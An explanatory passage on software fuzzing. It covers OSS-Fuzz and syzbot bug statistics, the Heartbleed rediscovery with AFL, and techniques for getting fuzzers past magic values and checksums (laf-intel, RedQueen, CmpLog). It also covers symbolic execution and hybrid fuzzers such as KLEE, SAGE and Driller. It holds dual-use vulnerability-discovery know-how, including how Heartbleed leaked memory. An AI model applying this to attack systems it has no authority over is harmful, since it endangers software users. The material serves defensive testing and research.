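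The study's results for coverage, the share of a project's source lines that the fuzzers run, are harder to interpret. Median coverage across projects rose fastest in the first 200 sessions and kept rising after that. Its correlation with the session number was 0.962, where 1 would mean that it rose with every session. Within individual projects, however, the median correlation was 0.006, so the typical project showed almost no trend. In mbedtls, an encryption library, coverage fell almost steadily (a correlation of −0.99) because the code kept growing while the fuzzers ran about the same number of lines.

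Both results can be true because the group of projects changes. Nearly all the projects contribute to the early sessions, but only about 100 had been in the service long enough to reach session 2,092, the last in the coverage analysis. If the long-standing projects have better coverage, the median will rise even if no project improves. The correlation of 0.962 is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that continuous fuzzing steadily increases coverage.

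The study also compared sessions that found a bug with sessions that did not:

| Change in coverage | Sessions with a bug | Sessions without |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| Unchanged | 20.5% | 61.0% |
| Fell | 27.9% | 18.4% |

Bugs are clearly associated with both increases and decreases in coverage. This does not show that reaching new code exposed them, since a large update by the developers can both change coverage and introduce a bug.

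### Why memory errors make up so much of the total

Ruohonen and Rindell sorted syzbot's reports by type in *Empirical Notes on the Interaction Between Continuous Kernel Fuzzing and Development* (2019). The table combines their figures for open and fixed bugs and shows how each type is usually detected.

| Type of report | Share | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18.9% | A check written by kernel developers |
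| Use after free | 16.9% | Kernel version of AddressSanitizer |
| General protection fault | 14.7% | The processor |
| Out-of-bounds read or write | 14.1% | Kernel version of AddressSanitizer |
| Failed assertion | 12.8% | A check written by kernel developers |
| Uninitialized value | 5.8% | Kernel version of MemorySanitizer |
| Deadlock or stall | 3.1% | Timers and lock checks in the kernel |
| Null pointer | 1.0% | The processor |
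| Other | 12.7% | Various |

A general protection fault usually means that the kernel tried to use a bad address. If these faults count as memory errors, just over half of the reports are memory errors.

Every bug type in the table triggers some mechanism that stops the kernel or makes it print an error message. Nogikh points out that the kernel detects its own bugs, while syzkaller only stresses it and reads the messages. Use-after-free errors are common in the table partly because AddressSanitizer checks for them on almost every memory access. Reading memory that the program never wrote to usually has no visible effect, so most of those bugs would be missing from the table without MemorySanitizer, which tracks such memory.

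Integer errors have no row of their own. When a sum is too large for the space set aside for it, the processor typically keeps the part that fits and continues. A fuzzer reports the error only if a sanitizer checks the arithmetic or the wrong number later causes an illegal memory access. In the second case, the report will probably describe the access rather than the integer error. By 2023 syzbot was using a sanitizer that covers some arithmetic errors. Developers dealt with 30 per cent of that sanitizer's reports within 45 days, compared with 20 per cent for AddressSanitizer and 10 per cent for hung tasks.

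Hangs are hard to interpret because a run that exceeds the tester's chosen time limit may be stuck forever or just slow. Ding and Le Goues list timeouts among the problematic results of OSS-Fuzz, along with runs that use too much memory and "flaky" bugs, which do not appear every time.

The shares therefore depend heavily on which detectors the testers turn on, and they are a poor guide to which mistakes programmers make most often.

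### Heartbleed

The best-known test of what fuzzing can find concerns Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web. The flaw first appeared in version 1.0.1 in March 2012 and became public in April 2014. Shirai and colleagues cite a figure of about two million exposed web servers.

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL's heartbeat feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The sender supplies some data and states its length, and the receiver sends the same data back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the data. If a sender supplied a few bytes and claimed to have sent 32,768, the server also sent back whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

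In *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015), Hanno Böck, who runs the Fuzzing Project, describes trying to find the flaw with AFL a year after its disclosure. AFL could supply inputs only as files, but OpenSSL receives its messages over a network. So Böck wrote a small program, `selftls`, that passed messages between an OpenSSL client and an OpenSSL server in memory. The program saved each message to a file and could replace any message with a file he chose. He fuzzed only the client's opening message, and a saved copy of it was his only seed.

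He compiled OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version, with AddressSanitizer. To speed up the runs, he used an encryption key too short to be secure. He also removed AFL's memory limit, because the sanitizer reserves far more memory than it uses. AFL recorded its first crash after about six hours. Heartbleed had caused an illegal read of 32,768 bytes that ran past the end of a 17,736-byte block.

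The list of running routines in the crash report shows that the server was still waiting for the client's greeting when it entered the heartbeat code, so AFL must have turned the greeting into a heartbeat. The first byte of the message gives its type, 22 for a greeting and 24 for a heartbeat, so changing that byte would have been enough. The false length, 32,768, is also easy for AFL to produce. In binary it is a 1 followed by fifteen 0s, which AFL could have made by flipping a bit or inserting one of its preset troublesome values.

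AFL had no built-in information about heartbeats, but it needed the harness and sanitizer that Böck supplied. The harness, `selftls`, let it send messages to this code. Without the sanitizer, its oracle would have missed the error, because reading past a block rarely crashes a program.

Böck tried not to use what he knew about the flaw, but he knew this version of OpenSSL contained it. He acknowledges that AFL was barely known when Heartbleed became public, and that he had failed to get an earlier version to work with AddressSanitizer. His experiment shows that a general-purpose fuzzer could find Heartbleed in 2015, but not that someone should have found it this way before 2014. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw first, and the security company Codenomicon found it separately with a fuzzer built for this protocol.

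On the day Böck published his results, Zalewski (2015) asked on a security mailing list why nobody had done this before, and whether it had been "too counterintuitive to set this up". Arnold (2015) replied that storing network messages as files was clever, but would not extend far beyond the opening exchanges of a handful of protocols. Harnesses still limited the fuzzing of OpenSSL years later. In 2024 Google announced an illegal memory write in the library that had probably been there for two decades. According to Google, quoted in The Hacker News (2024), the existing human-written harnesses could not have exposed it. Google had begun using language models to write new ones.

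### Do the counts overstate the achievement?

Duplicates are a smaller problem in these totals than in AFL's counts of "unique" crashes. An older copy of the OSS-Fuzz page, kept by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, links Google's total to an issue-tracker search that excludes both duplicates and reports that developers decided not to fix. Shirai and colleagues collected 72,660 reports, of which developers had fixed 56,173, or 77 per cent. Kilian and Ingram (2026) claim in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero rate of false alarms. They work for Google, but the claim is plausible, since a crash normally comes with an input that developers can run themselves. Syzbot's reports are less reliable. Nogikh acknowledges that some are false, and that syzbot sometimes merges unrelated crashes into one report, which lowers the total.

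Severity is a bigger problem, particularly in the kernel. Tso (2026), a Linux file system developer, writes in *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, a message to the kernel mailing list, that the syzbot bugs he sees require things like administrator rights or a maliciously corrupted disk image that the user mounts without checking. He says that no threat model he or his managers care about includes these cases. An administrator can already do almost anything on the machine, so many of these bugs would not count as vulnerabilities. Tso's account covers one area of the kernel, and he accepts that other developers' experiences may differ.

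However, Handa (2026), replying to Tso, argues that ignoring a minor bug in one part of the kernel can prevent syzbot from discovering critical ones elsewhere. If a common sequence of calls crashes the kernel early, the fuzzer rarely tests what comes after it.

Reports can also make a bug look milder than it is. Syzbot names each bug after its first symptom, and the run stops there. *SyzScope* (2021), a study of the security impact of syzbot's findings, points out that the first symptom does not reveal the worst a bug can do. A bug reported as an illegal read might have gone on to make an illegal write, which is usually more useful to an attacker. Shirai and colleagues count all bugs alike, regardless of severity.

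OSS-Fuzz found a bug in the first fuzzing session for more than a third of projects, which suggests that it began with plenty of easy targets, code that nobody had fuzzed properly. Shirai and colleagues describe these as mostly prominent projects that probably had thorough testing and code review, so people checking the code had missed bugs that a fuzzer could find easily.

The totals also leave out how long each bug was available to attackers. Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024) found in *SyzRetrospector* that syzbot took more than 405 days on average to find a bug. In a sample of 559 bugs, an average of 331 days passed before syzbot was capable of finding them. The totals also don't show what share of bugs fuzzers missed. That share may be substantial in the kernel, since Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reports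 that a language model found more after nine years of syzbot.

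## Why do magic values and checksums stop a fuzzer, and what gets it past them?

A coverage-guided fuzzer makes steady progress through a check only if the program takes a different branch for a partly correct input. Many checks have no such branches, so the code behind them may stay untested for a whole campaign.

### One comparison, 4.3 billion guesses

The "bad!" program took a guided fuzzer about 10 seconds because it checked the letters one at a time. A programmer could just as well write the check as a single comparison:

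```
if (word == 0x21646162)
  abort();
```

The number is "bad!" with the last character first, which is how most processors store four bytes when they load them at once. The processor compares all 32 bits in one instruction, so "badz" takes the same edge as "zzzz" and AFL discards it. The fuzzer is back to random guessing, which takes an average of about 4.3 billion runs, or 50 days, if the input is only four bytes long. If the four bytes are at the start of a 1,000-byte file, and the fuzzer overwrites four neighbouring bytes at a random position on each run, the average rises to more than 130 years.

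A magic value is a constant that an input must contain for the program to continue. Magic values are common in file formats. Every PNG image starts with the same eight bytes, and each block inside the file has a four-letter code for its type. This is partly why AFL would struggle to build a PNG from "hello". Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* gives a comparison with a 14-character password as an example of a hopeless check. There are about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> possible strings of that length.

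A good seed gives the fuzzer the constants it contains, but doesn't help it find missing ones, such as the code that identifies a rarely used type of block.

### Why a good seed does not help with a checksum

A PNG file stores its data in blocks called chunks. Each chunk holds its length, its type, its data and a CRC-32, a 32-bit checksum computed from the type and the data. The decoder recomputes the checksum and treats the chunk as damaged if the result differs from the stored one.

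If AFL flips one bit in the data of a chunk in a valid image, the stored checksum no longer matches, and the decoder rejects the chunk before processing its data. A CRC-32 always detects a change confined to 32 neighbouring bits, which covers every bit flip, small addition and preset value that AFL tries in its systematic pass. Larger random changes get through about once in 4.3 billion attempts. The fuzzer needs to get a magic value right only once because it is the same in every file, but a checksum has to be right again after every change, so almost every input derived from a valid seed is invalid.

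The pixel data are harder still. PNG compresses them and stores a second checksum, an Adler-32, inside the compressed stream. To change a single pixel without the decoder rejecting the file, the fuzzer would have to correct the inner checksum and then the outer one.

In *TaintScope* (2010), Wang, Wei and colleagues describe fuzzers as ineffective when the program rejects most malformed inputs early in its run. AFL's *Limitations* lists encryption, checksums, cryptographic signatures and compression as obstacles for any brute-force tool when they "wholly wrap" the data. It suggests commenting out the check or writing a postprocessor, a routine that repairs each changed input before the program reads it.

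### Supplying the constant, or splitting it

The simplest way to get a fuzzer past a magic value is to put the value in its dictionary, because the fuzzer inserts each entry whole. With 50 entries and a 1,000-byte file, there are at most about 50,000 ways to overwrite part of the file with an entry, and trying them all takes less than a minute at 1,000 runs a second.

Someone has to know the constants to write a dictionary, although AFL comes with ready-made ones for several common formats. According to AFL's documentation, the fuzzer also extracts likely keywords from its seeds by flipping bytes and tracking how coverage changes, but this "isn't nearly as good" as a supplied dictionary. AFL++ includes a compiler that automatically collects constants from the program's code.

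In August 2016 a programmer nicknamed laf-intel announced a different approach in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations*, a thread on the AFL users' mailing list. The compiler rewrites the program so that a 32-bit comparison becomes four nested one-byte comparisons. The program still accepts exactly the same inputs, but each correct byte now leads to a new edge, as in the original "bad!" example. The version described in AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation* also splits 16-bit, 64-bit, string, and floating-point comparisons.

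In *Steelix*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) calculate how many runs a fuzzer needs to find the word "MAZE", which crashes their example program. It needs up to 2<sup>32</sup> runs if the program compares the whole word at once, but only up to 4 × 2<sup>8</sup>, or 1,024, if it compares one letter at a time. The second figure is a best case because it assumes the fuzzer works on the right letter each time.

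Laf-intel's rewriting needs the program's source code, and it leaves the fuzzer to find the right position in a long file by chance. *Steelix*, built by Li and colleagues, addresses both problems. It works on compiled programs and records how many bytes in a row match at the start or the end of each comparison. If changing the first byte of "XXXX" to "M" produces a match, the tool saves "MXXX" and concentrates on the neighbouring bytes, where the rest of the constant probably is. On three of five real programs, it covered an average of 12.7 per cent more lines than an AFL version for compiled programs. However, it was slower than laf-intel's method, which allowed more than seven times as many runs per second in the Steelix developers' own measurements.

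Early results for such methods appeared in the AFL mailing list thread, where Konstantin Serebryany, a libFuzzer developer, replied that the post had inspired him to add something similar to libFuzzer. His version counts how many bits differ between the two compared values and treats each new count at a given comparison as new coverage. Starting from one small PNG image, it covered almost 50 per cent more edges than ordinary libFuzzer after 30 minutes on ten processors. On woff2, a web font library, ordinary libFuzzer was stuck at a coverage score of 24 after two million runs, while the new version had reached 173 after 1.1 million.

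Zalewski tried the compiler feature behind this on a JPEG and a PNG decoder and found that AFL ran "neck-to-neck" with and without it for the first several hours. Tracing the comparisons slowed AFL by about 15 per cent, which seemed to cancel out the gain. AFL did slightly better with the feature in some experiments, such as those that began with a file that was not an image. Both men called their own benchmarks crappy. Their results are compatible, because splitting a constant matters most when the seeds don't already contain it.

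Splitting comparisons helps much less with checksums. If the compiler split the CRC-32 comparison into four one-byte comparisons, AFL could correct one stored checksum byte by byte. But it would then have recorded all four edges, so the next time it changed the data, a partly correct checksum would produce no new coverage, and AFL would discard the input.

Li and colleagues give a harder case, in which the program computes a hash of the whole input and compares the hash with a constant. Changing any one byte of the input can change every byte of the hash, so there is no single place in the file where a correct byte would go, and *Steelix* skips such comparisons.

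### Copying the answer out of the program

All of these methods except the dictionary still rely on guessing. But a program has to load a constant to compare an input with it, and a fuzzer can read the constant at that point. Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues built a fuzzer on this observation in *REDQUEEN* (2019). They call the underlying pattern input-to-state correspondence, meaning that input bytes often appear nearly unchanged in the program's memory or registers.

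Their example is a program that checks whether the first eight bytes of its input are "MAGICHDR". Guessing would take about 18 quintillion runs. RedQueen proceeds as follows, starting from the input "TestSeedInput":

1. It runs the program once and records both sides of every comparison. In this case, the two sides are "deeStesT" and "RDHCIGAM", because the processor stores the bytes in reverse order.
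2. It turns each pair into a replacement rule. It reverses the order of the bytes, which gives "replace TestSeed with MAGICHDR". It also produces versions in which the number is one higher and one lower, since the program might be testing for "less than" rather than "equal to".
3. It looks for "TestSeed" in the input, replaces it, and runs the program on "MAGICHDRInput".
4. It keeps the new input if the run reaches new code, and otherwise drops it.

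A wrong guess about which bytes to replace wastes only a run or two, so the method can rely on rough guesses about how the program works and doesn't need a model of the processor or of library functions. Recording the comparisons makes a run at least 50 times slower, but RedQueen does this only when it has found a new seed, so the millions of ordinary runs that follow are unaffected.

The replacement in step 3 is easy because "TestSeed" occurs only once. In many files the recorded value occurs in thousands of places. The smallest valid image of ext4, a Linux file system, is 64 kilobytes long and consists mostly of zeros. If the program compares a zero from this file with a constant, the constant might belong in any of more than 60,000 places.

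RedQueen narrows these down with a step called colorization. It overwrites the whole file with random bytes and runs the program. If the coverage changes, it restores the original bytes, splits the range in half and repeats the process on each half. This usually takes a few hundred runs. The resulting file takes the same path as the original but contains as many random bytes as possible. When RedQueen records the comparisons again, the compared value is a random string instead of zero. That string probably occurs only once in the file, so it marks the right position.

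Sometimes the program changes the input slightly before comparing it, for example by turning the digits "4312" into a number. RedQueen tries each conversion on a short list. Most of the new paths it found came from values that were copied with at most some padding or reversal, and only 1.2 per cent came from values written as digits.

RedQueen's developers compared it with other fuzzers on several tests, including LAVA-M, a set of four small programs into which researchers had inserted 2,265 bugs. In five-hour runs, RedQueen found all but two of them, along with more than 300 others that LAVA-M's creators had inserted but considered unreachable. *Steelix* reported 272 bugs for the same set. The test favors RedQueen because the bugs are artificial and lie behind comparisons with constants, which RedQueen is built to solve. The other tools' figures also come from their own papers and from different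 machines.

A fairer test used eight programs from binutils, a collection of tools for handling compiled code. Each fuzzer started from a single line of characters unrelated to any file format and ran five times, for ten hours each time. RedQueen reached the most code on all eight programs. Its lead was statistically significant except against laf-intel's method on one program and AFLFast on another. RedQueen also found more new inputs per minute by copying compared values than by any other mutation on six of the eight. The developers report 65 new bugs in real software, ten of them in Linux file system drivers, and 16 entries in the CVE catalogue.

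AFL++ has its own version of the method, called CmpLog. The user compiles the program a second time with code that logs every comparison, and AFL++ uses that copy to look up values. According to AFL++'s guide, CmpLog usually works better than splitting comparisons, provided the program does not transform its input before comparing it. *BullsEye* (Ralli and Coppa, 2026) adapts CmpLog for firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, because AFL++'s version for programs without source code supports only two processor families.

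Neither RedQueen nor CmpLog has information about what a file header is for. Both copy a value from one place to another and check whether coverage increases. The human insight in their design, mainly in the short list of conversions, is about how programs in general treat their input.

The method fails when the input no longer resembles the value that the program compares. Aschermann and colleagues mention compressed data, strings used to look up a number in a table, and base64, which writes binary data as text. They could easily add a conversion for base64, but compression and table lookups are harder, and they believe that tools which solve equations for the right input would struggle with them too.

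### Removing the check and repairing the input

Checksums need a further technique, because the right value changes with the data. Most testers remove the check from the copy of the program that they fuzz. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* includes this in the first step of its recommended workflow. AFL++'s compilers set a marker named `FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION`, and the programmer writes code that skips the check only when the marker is present, so the product that users receive keeps its checksum.

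Removing the checks that block a fuzzer takes little work and is effective, but it requires the source code and a person who understands which checks are safe to skip. If a check was protecting the program, for example by making sure that a length is not too large, removing it causes crashes that can't happen in the real program. Even when a crash is genuine, the input that triggers it has the wrong checksum, and somebody has to correct the checksum before the input will crash the real program.

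TaintScope automated most of this work in 2010. It traces which input bytes affect each comparison, and treats a comparison that depends on many of them as a likely checksum. It then forces the check to succeed, fuzzes the altered program, and corrects the checksums in any crashing inputs by symbolic execution. T-Fuzz, by Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer (2018), does something similar for any check that the fuzzer cannot satisfy. It removes the check, starts a new fuzzing run on the altered program, and tries to repair the crashing inputs later. Aschermann and colleagues criticise T-Fuzz for spending time on dead ends, since it doesn't filter out false results while it fuzzes. They were promoting a rival tool, but T-Fuzz's design does create that risk.

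RedQueen also forces checksum comparisons to succeed, but it repairs every promising input before storing it. It treats a comparison as a possible checksum if one side appears in the input, neither side is a fixed constant, and the values change when colorization randomises the file. The example in the paper has two checksums, one inside the other:

```
if (bytes 0-7 == sum of bytes 8 to end)
  if (bytes 8-15 == sum of bytes 16 to end)
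    if (bytes 16-17 == "RQ")
      bug();
```

With both checksum checks disabled, the fuzzer finds the input "01234567abcdefghRQ", which reaches the bug in the altered program. RedQueen then reads the values that the two disabled checks would have compared. The inner sum should be 163, because the codes for "R" and "Q" are 82 and 81. The outer sum should be 967. Writing both numbers at once would fail, because the outer sum covers the bytes that hold the inner sum and changes when they are overwritten.

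RedQueen therefore starts with the last comparison. It writes 163 into bytes 8 to 15 and runs the program again. The outer sum is now 326, and RedQueen writes that into bytes 0 to 7. Finally, it runs the input on the unaltered program. The input triggers the bug, and RedQueen adds it to the queue. If the repair had failed, RedQueen would have discarded the input and restored the check, in case it had disabled something that was not a checksum.

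To check an input, the program has to compute the correct checksum, and RedQueen copies that value instead of computing its own.

The developers measured the effect on lodepng, a small PNG library, with 15 one-hour runs per setting. They compared RedQueen with kAFL, the AFL-style fuzzer they had built it on.

| Fuzzer | Checksums removed by hand | Checksums in place |
|---|---|---|
| kAFL | Little code reached | Very little code reached |
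| kAFL with a dictionary | Much more | Very little code reached |
| RedQueen, no dictionary | As much as kAFL with a dictionary, slightly later | As much as with checksums removed |

The dictionary did not help while the checksums were in place, as one would expect if a correct chunk type with an incorrect checksum gets the fuzzer no further. RedQueen did about as well without help as kAFL did after a person wrote a dictionary and removed the checks. The test covered only one small library, and the inner checksum is behind compression, which RedQueen cannot undo in general.

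### Checks that stop an attacker too

Anyone can compute a CRC-32, because the formula is public and uses no secret. An attacker who wants to send a malicious PNG image can change the data and recompute the checksum. In Anderson and Needham's terms, a checksum is a defence for Murphy's computer, where the damage is accidental. It stops a fuzzer but doesn't protect the bugs behind it from an attacker, so removing the check in a test build gives a more accurate picture of what an attacker can reach. Leaving the check in is more dangerous, because a long campaign without a crash might mean only that the decoder never ran.

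Compression is a similar obstacle. Changing one byte of a compressed input usually garbles everything after it, but an attacker can write any data he likes and then compress it. Testers can do the same by having a postprocessor compress each input, or they can fuzz the code that runs after decompression.

Unlike a checksum, a digital signature can't be computed from the data alone. The signer also uses a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A phone that accepts only signed updates holds only the public key. It can detect a wrong signature but never computes the right one, so RedQueen can't copy it. The phone does arithmetic on the signature before comparing anything, and reversing that arithmetic would take the private key. If RedQueen disabled the check, it couldn't repair the signature without the private key, so it would put the check back.

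Bugs behind a signature check are therefore out of reach for an attacker without the key, as long as the check itself is sound. A tester who removes the check may find many crashes in the update code. These are real bugs, and they become vulnerabilities if the key leaks, someone who holds it turns hostile, or the verification code has a flaw. Because the verification code has to read untrusted data, it is worth fuzzing the program with the check in place as well.

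Message authentication codes, such as HMAC, fall between checksums and signatures. AFL++'s guide mentions HMAC alongside checksums as something to remove. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the receiver computes the correct code itself and compares it with the one in the message. If a tester runs the receiving program on his own machine, the key is in its memory, and a tool like RedQueen could in principle copy the correct code from the comparison, which a stranger on the network could not do. The fuzzer would get past a check that stops most attackers, so the tester would have to find out who else has the key before calling the bug a vulnerability.

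Data encrypted with a key that only a laptop's owner knows is hard for anyone else to tamper with usefully. On an encrypted web connection, however, the server agrees on keys with whoever connects, including an attacker. Encryption hides the traffic from third parties, but anyone who can connect can still reach bugs behind it.

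## What can symbolic execution reach that fuzzing cannot, and where does it fail?

If a program does arithmetic on its input before a check, RedQueen may find nothing useful to copy. Symbolic execution can often work out an input that passes the check, but producing each input this way takes far more computing time than a fuzzer's random change.

### A ten-line program

```
x = read_32_bit_number();
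square = x * x;
if (x > 10) {
  if (square == 152399025)
    abort();
  else
    reject();
} else {
  reject();
}
```

This program is adapted from an example in the slides for *Driller* (2016), by Stephens, Grosen and colleagues. It crashes only if the square of its input is 152,399,025. If `square` has room for the full result, only one 32-bit input causes the crash, so random guessing would again take about 50 days. RedQueen would search the input for the square in order to replace it with the constant, but the square would not be there.

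A symbolic executor might start by running the program on the number 593:

1. It treats the input as an unknown, X, and keeps the actual value, 593, beside it.
2. On line 2, it stores the expression X × X alongside the actual square, 351,649.
3. On line 3, 593 is greater than 10, so it records the condition X > 10.
4. On line 4, the squares differ, so it records the condition X × X ≠ 152,399,025.
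5. It reverses the last condition and passes both to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver has to find an X greater than 10 whose square is 152,399,025, and it returns 12,345.

The next run, on 12,345, crashes the program after only one solver query. The conditions recorded along a run are called its path condition. Any input that satisfies all of them follows the same path through the program, and reversing one of them gives an input that leaves the path at that branch.

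Researchers call this version concolic execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic", because it runs a real input through the program along with the unknown. The older version has no real input. When it reaches a branch that could go either way, it follows both sides and keeps a separate path condition for each.

### KLEE and SAGE

Cadar, Dunbar and Engler described a tool of the second type in *KLEE* (2008). They tested it on all 89 stand-alone programs in GNU Coreutils, which includes everyday Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`. On average, KLEE's tests ran more than 90 per cent of the lines in each program. In about 89 hours, it covered 16.8 percentage points more of the code than the test suite the developers had built up over fifteen years.

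A fuzzer with AddressSanitizer checks each memory access only for the address that the current input produces, while KLEE uses a solver to check whether any value allowed by the path condition would make the access illegal. In `tr`, a small program that replaces characters in text, KLEE followed a path through five branches to a line that skips ahead in a string without checking whether the string has ended. The solver found that the string could already have ended there, and KLEE produced a command that triggers the error, `tr [ "" ""`. Within two minutes, KLEE had generated 37 tests that together ran every executable statement in the program.

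Across 452 programs, KLEE found 56 serious bugs. Ten were in Coreutils, and three of those had gone unnoticed for more than 15 years, so they were already there when Miller's group tested some of these utilities with random input in 1995. However, the programs are small. The 89 Coreutils utilities total about 61,000 lines, an average of under 700 each, not counting a shared library.

Cadar and colleagues also used KLEE to compare 67 Coreutils programs with their counterparts in BusyBox, a version of the same tools for small devices, and found many inconsistencies. When two programs are supposed to do the same thing, an input that gives different results reveals a mistake in at least one of them, even if neither crashes. Researchers have since looked for such mistakes in other ways. A 2026 study, for example, tested symbolic execution driven by a language model on logic flaws.

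Microsoft's SAGE, also described in 2008, uses the concolic method. It runs a program on a valid file, records the conditions along that run, and reverses them one at a time, which can produce thousands of new files from a single run of a large program. Its developers later credited it with about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7. Windows is far larger than anything in Coreutils, but starting from a real file lets SAGE begin deep inside a program instead of at its first branch.

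### Thirty branches, a billion paths

Following both sides of every branch soon becomes impossible. This loop counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a text of 30 characters:

```
for (i = 0; i < 30; i++)
  if (text[i] == 'a')
    count = count + 1;
```

Each character either is an "a" or isn't, regardless of the others, so the number of paths doubles with every character. Thirty characters give 2<sup>30</sup> paths, or about 1.07 billion. At a millisecond each, covering them all would take more than 12 days, and with 40 characters it would take about 35 years. AFL avoids this problem because it does not record whole paths.

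This growth is called path explosion, and it affects even simple programs. With memory capped at one gigabyte, KLEE had up to 95,982 unfinished paths at once on `hostid`, a utility that prints a number identifying the computer. The average peak across the Coreutils programs was 51,385.

KLEE also splits paths when a memory address depends on the input. If a pointer could refer to any of five objects in memory, KLEE makes five copies of the path and assumes a different object in each. An alternative, treating memory as one long row of bytes, produced equations that its solver could almost never handle.

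### What a solver cannot solve

Even on a single path, the solver usually takes most of the time. Solving the equations is an NP-complete problem, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every case of such a problem. Much of KLEE's design therefore aims to reduce the solver's work. If the path condition is i < j, j < 20 and k > 0, and KLEE needs to know whether i could be 20, it leaves out k > 0 because k doesn't affect i. KLEE also stores earlier answers and reuses them. For example, if a set of conditions has no solution, it still has none after another condition is added.

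In practice, solvers cannot invert cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles data of any length into a short number, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the number. If a program stores a hash and accepts only an input that produces it, the solver has to undo every round of scrambling. But if the program hashes part of the input and compares the result with a number elsewhere in the input, the executor can compute the hash and write it there, much as RedQueen does with checksums.

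*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system of the same name that won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, gives an example of a check that a solver cannot pass but a language model can. The example is a simplified version of a practice target based on Jenkins, a tool for building software. The program runs a command supplied by the user only if a field called `x-evil-backdoor` has the same SHA-256 hash as the phrase "breakin the law". The phrase is in the source code, so a language model that reads the code can put it in the field without reversing the hash. If the programmer had stored only the hash of a long, random phrase, the model could not have passed the check either.

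### Functions that the tool does not understand

A symbolic executor has to track its unknowns through everything the program does, including calls to the operating system and to libraries that it cannot analyse. Someone has to write a model of each such function, describing how its results depend on its inputs. KLEE comes with models for files and command-line arguments, and can simulate failed system calls. Without a model, the executor typically keeps the actual value the function returned and stops tracking how it depends on the unknowns.

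Kim and colleagues found that SymCC, a compiler that builds concolic execution into C programs, had models for only 30 functions in the standard C library. It had no model for `recv`, which receives data from a network. If a program gets its input through `recv`, SymCC treats the bytes as fixed numbers and so has no unknown values to solve for.

The team automated the search for these gaps by running a program three times, twice on the input "AAAA" and once on "BBBB", and comparing the conditions recorded at each branch. If a condition contains the code for "A" in one run and the code for "B" in another, a fixed value has replaced an unknown. The tool ignored differences between the two "AAAA" runs, because these come from something random, such as where the program stored its data. A language model then wrote the missing model, and the tool repeated the comparison to check it.

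This produced models for 13 functions before the contest, but the language model was often wrong and people had to correct its work. The comparison also required SymCC to record 10 to 100 times as many conditions as usual. The team decided not to run the procedure during the contest.

SymCC also failed to build 161 of the 411 C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz that the team tried. The team reduced the failures to two by fixing bugs in SymCC.

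### Calling the solver only when the fuzzer is stuck

A hybrid fuzzer uses random changes for speed and a solver to find exact values. Driller, an early and influential example, runs AFL until it stops finding anything new. Driller then traces AFL's saved inputs and uses the solver only to find inputs that make jumps AFL has never made. AFL continues from those inputs.

Stephens and colleagues think of a program as compartments separated by checks on exact values. For example, a program might read a command name and then its parameters. The solver finds the name, which must match exactly, and the fuzzer explores the parameters, which have many valid values.

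Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the qualifying round of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held from 2014 to 2016 in which machines found, exploited and repaired flaws without human help. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had commissioned the programs for the contest, and each contained at least one memory-safety flaw. The researchers allowed 24 hours for each program. Each had four processors for fuzzing, and Driller could also use 64 more, shared between all the programs, for symbolic execution.

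AFL alone crashed 68 of the 126 programs, and symbolic execution alone crashed 16. Driller crashed 77, six more than the two methods crashed between them. AFL got stuck on 41 of the 58 programs it failed to crash. The solver produced new inputs for only 13 of these, and nine of the 13 then crashed. On the other 17, AFL was still finding new paths when time ran out, so Driller never called the solver.

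One of the nine programs simulates an electrical circuit. It must first receive a 32-bit number, either 13980 to build a circuit or 809110 to examine one, and it rejects anything else. AFL got stuck after reaching 58 blocks of code. The solver found both numbers, but AFL soon got stuck again at a second check. After the solver passed that check, AFL reached another 271 blocks. A third round of solving supplied the exact codes for circuit components, and AFL then found a crash in the code that creates the components. The process took about two and a quarter hours.

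On the 13 programs where the solver helped, it accounted directly for only 15.1 per cent of the jumps found. AFL found 28.4 per cent before the solver's first contribution and 56.5 per cent afterwards, so the solver helped mainly by giving AFL new places to start.

Driller's total matched the top-scoring team's in the qualifying round, although, as Stephens and colleagues point out, that team worked under contest conditions and they did not. Eißfeldt (2016) told the AFL mailing list about the paper in *'Driller' tool uses AFL*, and Zalewski replied that the approach was viable, but that new bugs in real, well-fuzzed software would be stronger evidence. He also noted that Driller ran AFL on compiled programs through an emulator, which is slow and not where AFL does best. The figure of 68 may therefore understate what AFL can do with source code.

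QSYM, a hybrid fuzzer from 2018, supplied some of that evidence. Most earlier tools translated each instruction into a simpler intermediate language before analysing it. QSYM analyses the processor's own instructions directly, and only those that handle unknowns, which makes it much faster. If a full path condition is too hard to solve, QSYM may solve only the last part. The resulting input often fails to satisfy the full condition, but the fuzzer can check this quickly by running the program on it. The QSYM paper reports 13 new bugs in eight real programs, including the video tool FFmpeg, that AFL and OSS-Fuzz had already tested heavily.

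In *A Tight Integration of Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing* (2021), Vinçont, Bardin and Marcozzi still gave path explosion and slow constraint solving as the reasons for a lighter form of symbolic execution.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025. The organisers inserted flaws into open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, and seven automated systems had six or twelve hours for each task. The systems earned points for inputs that triggered the flaws and more points for correct repairs.

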